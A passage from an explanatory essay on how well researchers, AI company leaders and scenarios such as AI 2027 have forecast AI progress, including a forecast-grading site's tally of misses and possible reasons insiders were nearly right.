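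Working in the field didn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. The researchers who expected to wait until 2054 had all published at leading conferences, so they were among the people who would be expected to notice promising ideas early. Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad project, had predicted in 2021 that the best score on MATH would be 30% by July 2025, and thought other forecasters were too optimistic. The most accurate forecasters either worked at the leading companies or followed them very closely. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a small group of forecasters that many readers considered extreme, is among the most accurate forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, although it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

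Company leaders' records look worse if each prediction is graded as simply right or wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site collects the most publicized predictions, which are probably less accurate than the rest, and it counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true.

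AI company leaders may also have been nearly right for reasons other than knowledge. They want investors to expect fast progress, and people who already expected it were more likely to start or join these companies. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same optimism would have made them the worst forecasters in Todd's comparison. But they had access to unreleased models, which is an advantage when the main uncertainty is whether a recent acceleration will continue.
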